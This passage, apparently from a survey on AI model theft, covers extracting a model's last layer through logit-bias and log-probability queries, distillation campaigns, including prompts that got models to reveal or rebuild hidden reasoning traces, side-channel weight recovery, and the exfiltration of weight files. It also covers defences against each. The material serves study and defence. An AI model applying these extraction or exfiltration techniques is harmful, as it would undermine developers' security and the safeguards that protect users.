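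Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness. They collected nearly 6,000 complete answers from gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024, and the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true hidden size was 4,096, which would suggest about 7 billion active parameters, because designers usually choose powers of two and corrupted answers can only add apparent dimensions. The guess relies more on convention than on the measurement, which would also fit a hidden size of about 4,600.

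Finlayson and colleagues were more interested in how customers could use the method. They call the set of all answers a model can give its image, which changes whenever the last layer changes. A customer who sees new logits inside the same image can infer that the provider changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. Once someone has mapped the image, each further complete answer takes about 800 queries instead of many thousands, because a few thousand logits determine the rest.

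That shortcut also helps attackers recover other people's hidden prompts. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to reconstruct these prompts from the target model's log-probabilities. They compressed each set of log-probabilities to about as many numbers as the target has hidden dimensions, which let them use many consecutive outputs. On one set of coding prompts given to Llama 2 Chat, they recovered 60% word for word, compared with 17% for the best earlier method.

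### What the companies closed

The researchers thought of the attack in 2020 but realized only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial interfaces. In December 2023, they notified the companies. Google changed its interface after the usual 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. According to the post on *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, both restricted queries that combined log-probabilities with logit bias, which made the attack more expensive but did not prevent it. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

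Log-probabilities have since become harder to get. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them for Gemini models on Google's Vertex AI platform in July 2025. In 2026, developers reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a thread on Google's forum, that requests for them had started to fail. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, the user J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug and was told that the change was intended and that version 3 models no longer return log-probabilities. J_Kvt could still get them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

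OpenAI has also restricted access to log-probabilities. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not support them, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). In tests that users posted to the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, several older models, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, returned log-probabilities for the chosen token when reasoning was off, but requests for alternative tokens often caused errors.

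It is less clear whether OpenAI still offers logit bias. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) lists it as an option in OpenAI's Chat Completions interface in fall 2025, and the release notes for GPT-6 Astra do not list it among the removed features. The option is also common in software that organizations use to run models on their own servers, including vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp.

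Logit bias matters more than log-probabilities because an attacker can measure logits with bias alone. In the example, the attacker raises the bias on the fourth token until the model chooses it instead of the fifth. The model switches at a bias of 6, which is the gap between the two logits, and the attacker can find this value by repeatedly halving the search range. With a more efficient search over many tokens at once, Carlini and colleagues needed 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times as many as with log-probabilities. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues concluded that hiding log-probabilities was not enough in theory but that removing logit bias would work, because they knew of no way to recover full answers without it.

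Carlini and colleagues suggested a list of forbidden tokens as a replacement that would preserve some of the uses of logit bias. They also tried disguising a model's size by adding fake dimensions of random noise to its last layer, which made GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 dimensions instead of 768.

### How much the chosen token reveals

In exact arithmetic, an attacker who sees only the chosen token should learn only the differences between logits, because adding 1 to every logit never changes which token is chosen, whatever the biases. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, found that the attacker can also learn the actual values because computers round.

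Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, and the spacing between neighboring values doubles at every power of two. Suppose two tokens have logits of 30 and 28, and the attacker adds 2 to the first and 4 plus a tiny amount, about 0.0000014, to the second. The spacing at 32 is too wide to preserve the tiny amount, so both sums round to 32 and tie. If the logits were 29.875 and 27.875, with the same gap, both sums would fall just below 32, where the spacing is half as wide. The second sum would then stay slightly larger, and the second token would win. If the first token wins ties, the attacker can tell from the model's choice which pair of logits it has.

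Under fixed running conditions and with a known range for the logits, Chen and Gong's method finds both values exactly in at most 52 queries. They used it to recover the complete last layer of TinyStories-260K, a very small model with 512 tokens and 64 hidden dimensions, again up to an unknown invertible matrix. Each prompt took about 14,300 token choices. Nearly all of these were used to measure the differences between logits, as in the older attack. The number needed grows with the vocabulary, so a commercial model would require far more.

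The extra information is of little use to a thief because it does not affect the model's probabilities. The experiment matters more for showing that an interface can leak a last layer even when it returns only tokens. Chen and Gong propose subtracting the largest logit from all the others before adding any bias. This hides the logits' actual values but not the differences between them, so it would not stop the earlier attack.

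Without logit bias, the attacker sees only the top $K$ tokens. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, calculated how much this leaves undetermined for a single answer. Suppose the interface returns the $K$ highest logits out of a vocabulary of $V$, and the lowest of these is $\tau$. Each hidden logit can then be anything up to $\tau$. If $Z_A$ is the sum of $e$ raised to each visible logit, the hidden tokens together could have any probability from zero up to

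$$U_K = \frac{(V-K)\,e^{\tau}}{Z_A + (V-K)\,e^{\tau}}$$

If an interface showed only the top two logits for the example's second answer, 5 and 4, the three hidden tokens could have a combined probability as high as 45%, although the true figure is 10%. An interface that returned log-probabilities would reveal that 10%, because the visible probabilities would add up to 90%. Only the division of the 10% among the three tokens would remain unknown.

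Nie and colleagues measured both cases on a small Qwen3 model they had trained to solve math problems. With 20 visible tokens out of about 152,000, the average ceiling was 91% for raw logits, but the hidden probability was 18% for log-probabilities. Most commercial interfaces that returned scores gave log-probabilities, so the lower figure is more relevant. The analysis also assumes that the attacker cannot use bias to make hidden tokens visible.

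Withholding scores protects a model's abilities much less than it protects its exact probabilities. Nie and colleagues trained copies of the math model and measured how much each copy gained of the model's advantage over the untrained version. Copies trained on the top-scoring tokens gained 12% and those trained on all the logits gained 56%, but copies trained on the model's written solutions, which any customer can collect, gained 96%.

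### The ellipse

Nearly all language models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length just before the last layer, a step the example left out. With two hidden numbers, the rescaled states would all lie on a circle. Multiplying them by $W$ stretches the circle into an ellipse, so the model's answers would lie on that ellipse rather than anywhere on a plane. A real model's answers lie on the surface of an ellipsoid with thousands of dimensions.

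An attacker who knew the ellipse could determine the unknown matrix $G$ up to a rotation or reflection, because those are the only linear maps that turn a sphere into itself. Carlini and colleagues showed that this would remove about half of the unknown numbers in $G$, but they had no efficient way to do it for a large model.

In 2025, Finlayson and colleagues estimated the cost of determining a model's ellipse. This takes about $d^2/2$ answers from a model with $d$ hidden dimensions, whereas finding its size takes only about $d$. Each answer takes many queries, so the total number of queries grows slightly faster than $d^3$. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, the queries would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters priced like GPT-4 Turbo.

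The attacker would then have to fit an ellipse to the answers, which takes time proportional to $d^6$, so doubling the hidden size $d$ makes this 64 times slower. The researchers did this for a model with a million parameters and 64 hidden dimensions. From their small tests, they estimated that it would take thousands of years on 64 processors for a model with 70 billion parameters, though they warn against relying on such a long extrapolation.

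Because the ellipse is so hard to recover, it can serve as a signature. Someone who knows a model's ellipse can check whether a full set of log-probabilities lies on it. When Finlayson and colleagues compared four open models, each model's log-probabilities were closer to its own ellipse than to any other by several orders of magnitude. The test also distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the version saved just before it. A trusted third party could hold the ellipse and use it to settle a dispute over whether a company's model had produced a harmful output.

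This signature is weaker than a cryptographic one. The work needed to forge it grows only as a fixed power of the model's width, and a faster method of fitting ellipses may exist. A forger could also string together genuine answers to different prompts. Checking the signature requires log-probabilities, which companies increasingly withhold, and a provider can erase it by slightly altering the model's outputs.

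### Beyond the last layer

The last layer is a small part of a large model. In Llama 3 70B, it has 128,256 × 8,192 weights (vocabulary size times hidden dimension), or about 1.05 billion, which is 1.5% of the model's 70 billion parameters. The share is larger in small models, reaching about 13% in TinyStories-260K. The stolen layer cannot produce text without the rest of the model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for it beyond revealing the model's width and perhaps assisting other attacks.

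They also saw no obvious way to recover the second-to-last layer. The attack depends on the output being a fixed matrix multiplied by a short list of numbers, and that is no longer true once the nonlinear functions deeper in the model are involved. The layer-by-layer methods for small ReLU networks do not work on language models either.

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, took an approach that does not require working back through the layers. They built on earlier experiments in which researchers tabulated a language model's log-probabilities for various tokens after various sequences. A small number of independent patterns accounted for most of the table, much as two patterns accounted for every answer in the five-token example. Golowich and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm can learn any model with this property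 by querying its logits. The attacker must be able to choose the queries, because some models with the property are too hard to learn from samples of their text alone.

The result concerns a model's behavior, so it could in principle lead to a way of making a working copy without recovering the original weights. But it is a theorem about what an efficient algorithm can do, not a demonstration on a commercial model. It also assumes access to logits that the newest commercial interfaces no longer provide.

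## Copying a model by training on its answers

An outsider can copy much of what a language model can do without recovering any of its weights. In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. Distillation becomes an attack when someone trains a student on the outputs of a company's model without permission.

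The copier first writes prompts that call for the skill they want, such as several thousand math problems, then sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. Next, they train the student to produce the same answers. For a prompt $x$ and an answer made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the usual loss is

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability the student gives to each token of the teacher's answer, given everything before it. If the student gives the two tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the loss is about 2.08. Training adjusts the student's weights to make the answer likelier, and at probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 the loss is about 0.33. Finally, the copier tests the student on new problems, counting how often it agrees with the teacher (fidelity) or how often it is right (task accuracy).

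Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, ran this procedure under controlled conditions. Their teacher was a version of Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters, and one of their students was Llama-3.1-8B, with 8 billion. They took the roughly 7,500 training problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions, and had the teacher answer ten different wordings of each problem. At one answer per wording, that comes to about 75,000 queries. The student's accuracy on new problems rose from 43.6% to 73.4%.

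The student had about a fiftieth of the teacher's parameters and a different architecture, so it could not have contained the teacher's weights. To get the weights, a copier has to calculate them from the answers, which works only for small networks, or steal them from the machines that store them. The experiment tested only one skill. Diao and colleagues point out that copying a model's general ability takes far more queries, because the prompts must cover many subjects.

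A copy can still help an attacker recover the original model's training data, as Wang and Luan (2026) note in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, and the attacker can study the copy without querying the original again.

### Why copiers want the reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. The companies that run them often show customers only a summary and withhold the full text, called the reasoning trace. A final answer to a programming problem shows the student what to produce. The trace also shows which approaches the teacher tried, where it detected a mistake and how it chose the next step. The student can learn to imitate all of this token by token.

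Anthropic trained student models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8. A student trained on the full traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%, according to 许 in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. OpenAI made a similar comparison for coding and defensive security, and the students trained on exact traces again did better, as O’Shei (2026) reported in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. Both companies were defending their decision to hide the traces, so they had an interest in the result. The 8.6-point gap in Anthropic's test is also modest, so a copier with only summaries could still build a strong programming model.

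Some copiers ask the teacher to write new reasoning instead of trying to get the hidden text. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) describes prompts in which copiers asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already given and write it out step by step. In other prompts, they had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide. A developer can use such grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, where the student learns from its own attempts instead of imitating the teacher's text.

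### The campaigns reported in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI told US lawmakers that the Chinese company DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on American models, as The Deep View reported in *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Anthropic published more detailed accusations on February 23. It counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed them to three Chinese companies: more than 13 million to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek.

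Anthropic said it identified the companies from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. It said it traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. It also reported catching the MiniMax campaign while the campaign was still running, and seeing MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. These claims are more specific than most public accusations of this kind, but outsiders cannot check the attributions because Anthropic did not publish the underlying records.

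The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to how much a company gained. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are about 1% of the total, but twice as many as the roughly 75,000 that raised Llama's math score by 30 points. But that result covers only one skill in a small model, so it is weak evidence of how much a leading model gains from training on other models' answers.

In April, a White House memorandum accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale" distillation campaigns, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. In September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting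 billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the "critical core" of these companies' work.

The dates in the advisory's account of DeepSeek cannot all be right. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek collected data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models, but DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. All the Claude models on the agencies' list came out later, beginning with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, so they cannot have contributed to the original V3 or R1. The agencies may have meant the updated versions that DeepSeek released during 2025. Even then, DeepSeek could not have collected data from GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 during the stated period, because those models came out in August and September 2025.

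These errors make the advisory weak evidence about how DeepSeek trained any particular model. They do not clear DeepSeek, since the list also includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were available in time. The problem with the list for Moonshot is that it includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI offers for free download, so Moonshot did not need illicit access to use it.

Anthropic described further cases in its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026. A distillation case was the only misuse in the report that involved Anthropic's most capable models, the Fable and Mythos class. In October, Anthropic cited the report when it accused Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, of distilling the cybersecurity abilities of leading US models (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, Anthropic, 2026).

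*Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published by OpenAI on September 30, describes an attempt to obtain hidden reasoning directly. OpenAI's interface gives developers the reasoning in encrypted form so that a conversation can continue later. The copiers used a flaw, which OpenAI has since fixed, to get the model to reproduce the protected text in readable form without breaking the encryption. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, and that the number of users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when the company stopped the operation.

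OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of this activity to people working for Moonshot, but was unsure whether all of it was connected. It published no technical evidence for the attribution and told Johnson that it was withholding further information for security reasons.

### Replies and the case for ordinary practice

Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, but his article contains no reply from the company. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that the Chinese government warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models. That warning did not answer the factual accusations.

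Other critics questioned whether the companies had done anything unusual. Fortune (2026) reported doubts about the line between illicit distillation and standard industry practice, and about how US companies had collected their own training data. The accusers partly agree, since Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" and the three agencies call it legitimate and useful. Academic researchers also train small models on the answers of large ones, as Diao and colleagues did.

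The dispute is therefore mainly about permission and deception. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it complains of fake accounts, breaches of its terms of service and evasion of its regional restrictions. The complaint is strong if the attributions are right, but it would not apply to a company that openly bought answers from a developer whose terms allowed it. Anthropic also objects on safety grounds, because it expects copies to lack the original's safeguards against misuse, for example in biology and cybersecurity. That concern would remain even if the copier had paid for every answer.

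### Detecting copiers and altering answers

Copiers usually reach restricted models through resellers and large networks of accounts, which spread the requests so thinly that no single account stands out. In the July campaign against OpenAI, 4,000 users sent 16,000 prompts, an average of four each. Developers therefore look for signs that accounts are linked, such as shared payment methods, synchronized timing and thousands of variations on one prompt. OpenAI bans thousands of linked accounts in some weeks and tens of thousands in others, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026).

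The NSA, CISA and FBI also advise developers to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, so that the copier gets poorer training data. For example, researchers have proposed choosing tokens that make a student perform worse. Honest customers also get worse answers unless the developer can identify the copiers and alter only their answers. A watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text, can survive in a student and help prove where its training data came from, but it does not prevent the copying.

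Diao and colleagues designed their method, anti-distillation sampling, to preserve the quality of each customer's answers. A language model picks each token by a random draw, and the draws depend on a starting number called a seed. The method sorts prompts into groups by meaning, then sets the seed based on the group and how many times the account has asked about it. For example, an account's first question about percentages might get seed 17, and its second might get seed 52. Every other account would get the same two seeds for its first two questions on that topic.

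A customer with one account notices nothing, because the seed changes with each question. A copier who asks similar questions from 50 accounts gets 50 similar answers, and the student learns little more from them than from one. In the simplest version, where the model takes no prompt, the answers are identical. If the copier makes $T$ queries from each of $K$ accounts, the upper bound on the gap between the student's performance on its training data and on new data normally shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{KT}$, but under the defense it shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. With 50 accounts, the defense makes the bound about seven times higher.

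The table gives the accuracy of the students Diao and colleagues trained. They assumed the defense would assign the shared seed to similar prompts only 70% of the time.

| Student | Test | Before distillation | Trained on ordinary answers | Trained on answers under the defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K (math) | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | GSM8K (math) | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
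| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH (harder math) | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | MATH (harder math) | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval (programming) | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

The students kept between 56% and 81% of their gains, so the defense makes copying less efficient but doesn't stop it. An experiment with image generators, in which 50 accounts made a million queries in total, suggests that the defense has to work almost perfectly. The student's images scored 8.5 without the defense and 29.8 with it at full strength, where a lower score means the images are closer to real photographs. When only 70% of the randomness was shared and 30% of requests went to random groups, the score was 9.2, so the defense barely hindered the copier. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that a copier who worked out the groups could avoid the shared seeds, and that honest researchers who use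 many accounts would get less varied answers.

### Withholding the reasoning

Anthropic and OpenAI now put much of their effort into protecting reasoning traces. Anthropic prevents new developer accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation with some recent models, because copiers had used such edits to probe for hidden reasoning. It also runs classifiers that detect and block extraction attempts and, according to 许, wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests. Anthropic lowers the usage limits of accounts that keep trying and charges them for blocked requests.

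In October, Anthropic wrote that "early evidence" pointed to a reduction of around 90 to 99% in the data harvested by distillers. It based this estimate on the number of reasoning tokens they extracted, which it put at "10 to 100 times lower" than before, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). The estimate does not cover ordinary answers and summaries, which copiers can still collect. It also includes only the extraction Anthropic recognizes, so a copier who escaped its detectors would make the reduction look larger than it was. A 99% fall in extracted reasoning does not necessarily reduce what a student model learns by 99%.

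*Combatting adversarial distillation* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports results from OpenAI's own simulated attacks. The share of attempts that extracted protected reasoning from earlier prompts fell from 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O'Shei. The simulations are a more direct test than Anthropic's count because OpenAI knew about every attempt, but they cover only the methods OpenAI thought to try.

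O'Shei objects that customers pay for the hidden tokens and need them to supervise AI agents, since the first sign that an agent is going wrong often appears in its reasoning. The protection also costs developers money. Anthropic gave up what it called meaningful revenue by turning away copiers who would have paid for trillions of tokens, and it warned that the copiers can switch to another company's less protected model.

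## Taking weights from the machines that hold them

An attacker who can reach the computer that runs a model can copy the file that holds the weights, or measure the signals the chip gives off as it works, without needing the model's answers. Suppose the three hospitals sell their X-ray model inside a scanner. Even if the scanner's software keeps the weights locked, a clinic that buys the scanner can open the case and hold a probe next to the processor to measure its signals.

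### Guessing weights from a chip's signals

A chip's power use depends slightly on the numbers it is handling, and its changing currents give off radio waves. Physical effects that reveal information in this way are called side channels. Cryptographers have used them since the 1990s to recover secret keys from devices such as smart cards, and the same method works on neural networks because a chip builds up a neuron's weighted sum in stages:

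$$s_j = s_{j-1} + w_j x_j$$

An attacker who knows the input $x_j$ and has already recovered the earlier weights can calculate $s_{j-1}$, so only the weight $w_j$ is unknown. In correlation analysis, the attacker guesses a value for $w_j$, predicts how much power the chip would draw for various inputs, and compares the predictions with measurements.

Suppose the running sum is 1 and the chip draws more power when the new sum has more 1s in binary. If the weight is 3, inputs of 1, 3, 5 and 7 give new sums of 4, 10, 16 and 22, or 100, 1010, 10000 and 10110 in binary. The table compares a guessed weight of 3 with a guess of 5.

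| Input | Measured power | Number of 1s if the weight is 3 | Number of 1s if the weight is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 6.1 | 3 | 2 |

A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relation. The measurements have a correlation of about 0.996 with the predictions for 3 and −0.45 with those for 5. The attacker tries every possible weight, keeps the best match and moves on to the next weight. Four inputs would rarely be enough in practice, because thousands of other operations affect each measurement. The attacker records measurements from many runs, called traces, until the right guess stands out from the noise.

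In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues were the first to recover weights from a graphics processor (GPU) this way. They attacked two Nvidia Jetson boards, small computers for devices such as cameras and drones, by removing the heat sinks and placing a probe beside the chip. They already knew the model's architecture, and used a board of the same type to learn which moment in a trace corresponded to which weight.

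On the older board, they recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier with 16-bit weights. This took up to 20 million traces and ten days of recording. On the newer Jetson Orin Nano, they recovered 316 8-bit weights from the first layer, with an average of about 300,000 traces.

Calculating each 16-bit weight took six minutes. At that rate, one machine would need about 57 years to calculate the weights of a 5-million-weight model, although many machines could share the work. Horvath and colleagues thought they lacked the computing power for a full extraction, but that a well-funded company or state would have enough. They also expected deeper layers not to need more traces.

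*Kraken*, published by Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues in March 2026, made the attack more efficient. It targeted Tensor Cores, the parts of a GPU that specialize in multiplying matrices and do most of the computation in language models. A GPU runs its calculations in groups of 32 threads, and a group often multiplies one weight by several inputs at once. The researchers predicted the power use of the whole group instead of a single thread. They also combined measurements from different moments when the chip used the same weight.

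The researchers targeted a two-layer image network with 8-bit weights on a Jetson Orin Nano, again with a probe at the chip. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer with about 100,000 traces on average. Combining three measurements reduced the number of traces needed for one weight to just over 10,000. The attack relied on setting three of every four inputs to zero, so that each result depended on only one unknown weight. An attacker who could not choose the inputs would have to guess four weights together, from about 4 billion combinations instead of 256.

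### What happens in deeper layers

Deeper layers turned out to need more traces, contrary to the earlier expectation. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, a team that included three of the BarraCUDA researchers simulated an attacker with noise-free measurements. This attacker needed fewer than ten traces to recover the key of AES, a standard cipher, but 5,000 to make a working copy of an eight-layer image network and 20,000 for VGG-11, which has 11 layers. For ResNet-18, which has 21 layers to extract, 200,000 traces were not enough, and the computation cost over $5,000. The number of traces needed grew exponentially with depth, while the number of weights had little effect.

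One reason is that a trained network discards detail as it processes an image. Many of the values that reach its deeper layers are zero or hardly change from one image to the next, so the attacker can't find inputs that distinguish one guess from another. Another reason is rounding. In 16-bit arithmetic, neighboring numbers just above 8 are about 0.008 apart, so adding 0.001 or 0.002 to 8 leaves it at 8. With an input of 1, weights of 0.001 and 0.002 would therefore produce identical signals.

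The team then added noise at a level estimated from the BarraCUDA results and attacked a trained EfficientNet-B0. With 12.24 million traces, they recovered 33.9% of the first layer's weights exactly, but only 1.74% of the second layer's. The original BarraCUDA experiment had used random weights, and it had attacked each new weight using the true values of earlier ones, so mistakes could not build up.

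These are simulations, but they are strong evidence that better probes and more traces alone will not be enough to copy a deep network. A partial copy is still useful, because an attacker can keep the early layers, which are easiest to recover, and train the rest. In the simulations, this took much less training data than training the whole network from scratch.

### Signals picked up at a distance

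Kraken also reports a test on a language model, Llama 3.2 1B, running on an RTX 4090, a desktop GPU. The researchers placed an antenna 100 cm away behind glass and tried to recover one weight from each of three tables in the first layer. Each result combined eight weights, and the test assumed the attacker already knew seven of them, which left 5,106 possible values for the eighth. After 2 million traces, the correct value ranked first for one table, fifth for another and twelfth for the third.

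This experiment detected a trace of the weights in the signal but did not come close to copying the model, and Horvath and colleagues called the long-range attack "not yet practical". The attack that sets inputs to zero does not work on language models, because they convert each token into a fixed list of numbers that the attacker cannot choose freely.

A small add-on would be an easier target than a whole model. Many developers adapt a public model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. A table of 2,048 by 2,048 weights has about 4.2 million entries. LoRA can adjust it with two tables of 2,048 by 8, which together have 32,768 entries, or 0.8% as many. The attacker can download the original model and needs to recover only the extra weights. *Kraken* presents this as a possibility, but nobody has yet extracted a LoRA add-on this way.

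Architecture is easier to detect from a distance. In February 2026, Xiao, Feng and colleagues presented an attack called ModelSpy in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*. It works from up to six meters away, and through walls, with a receiver that fits in a backpack. In tests on five consumer GPUs, it identified the number and types of layers with 97.6% accuracy and settings such as layer size with 94.0% accuracy.

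ModelSpy recovers a model's architecture, not its weights. It tracks changes in memory traffic as the GPU moves from layer to layer, which depend on each layer's type and size. Recovering a weight requires detecting tiny differences within a single calculation. Knowing the architecture can still help an attacker train a substitute model, and Xiao and colleagues used such substitutes to design images that caused errors in the original.

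*Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes how an attacker can also recover prompts and answers from the radio signals a small local device emits while calculating the model's last layer.

A model in a data center is much harder to attack than any of these targets. It may have billions of weights in about a hundred layers, spread over many GPUs that each contain more processing units than a Jetson. An attacker might need a probe for each unit, inside a guarded building. Xiao and colleagues left attacks on models that run on several GPUs to future work, even though they were trying to recover only the architecture. For now, the realistic targets for weight extraction are small models in devices that the attacker owns. Manufacturers can protect these models by shuffling the order of multiplications or mixing random values into them, but both methods slow the device down.

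### Copying the stored file

Copying the file that stores the weights gives a thief the exact model, however deep it is. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) that the thief can run the model or train it further without doing any research. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organization RAND cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimated that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief would also need the architecture, but might be able to work it out from the file.

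RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. Some are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting out-of-date software or tricking an employee into revealing a password. Others include finding a poorly protected backup, bribing staff, compromising a supplier, breaking in with weapons, model extraction, distillation and side channels. Some of the tools are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

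The experts broadly agreed that insiders are a serious risk, but they disagreed widely about side channels. Blocking one route does little if another stays open, so RAND grouped defenses into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to the attackers they should stop. The table gives the largest operation each level should withstand, using the definitions that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint.

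| Level | Attackers | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 1 | Several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups; insiders, who have fewer resources but more access | 10 | Several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies, in routine operations | 100 | One year | $10 million |
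| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

At SL2, a company keeps the weights only on servers, never on staff laptops, and logs all sensitive uses. At SL3, employees can work with the weights only through software that makes them hard to copy, and no single person can approve the most sensitive access. RAND also recommended shielded processors, which protect weights while a model is running.

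The step from SL3 to SL4 matters because SL4 should stop attacks that, by RAND's estimate, the most capable countries can each carry out more than 100 times a year. In 2024, RAND concluded that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the attackers SL5 is meant to stop, and that developing the defenses might take five years.

In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart gave her personal estimate that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that a few might have started on SL4. She said the companies' levels were not public. If she was right, most of them could not have reliably stopped a routine operation by a leading state agency. According to the newsletter article *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the SL5 Task Force is trying to turn the highest level into a standard companies can adopt.

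RAND counted one clear case, and arguably a second, in which a developer had lost control of a leading model by 2024. It cited reports that a Meta language model leaked online in March 2023 and that Mistral's chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Public reports are a poor guide to how often states steal weights. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

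### Limits on outgoing traffic

A large model's weights take up far more space than the text it produces, which gives defenders an advantage. RAND cited an estimate that GPT-4's weights occupy terabytes. If a company limits the connection between its model servers and the outside world to 10 million bits per second, sending out one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, takes

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}}{10^{7}} = 800{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 9.3 \text{ days}$$

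Over a connection of 10 billion bits per second, the same theft would take about 13 minutes. The slower connection could carry roughly 300,000 tokens of text per second, at about four bytes per token. A thief who used all of the slower connection's capacity would crowd out customers' answers for more than nine days, giving the company time to notice, while using only a tenth would be harder to spot but would take three months.

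RAND recommended building this limit into the hardware, since an intruder who controls the servers might be able to change a limit set in software. Even a hardware limit would not stop someone from carrying out a disk. A thief could also shrink the file first by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which would cut the time to about 2.3 days but reduce the model's quality somewhat.

The limit does little to protect small files. A LoRA add-on with 10 million 16-bit weights would get through in 16 seconds, and an X-ray model with 25 million would take 40. The hospitals would therefore have to rely on controlling who can reach the file. RAND advises keeping weights on a few closely monitored systems and letting as few people as possible use them. Ordinary federated learning makes that difficult, because all three hospitals hold the weights and a thief needs to break into only the least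 secure one.

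## How a shared gradient reveals the training examples

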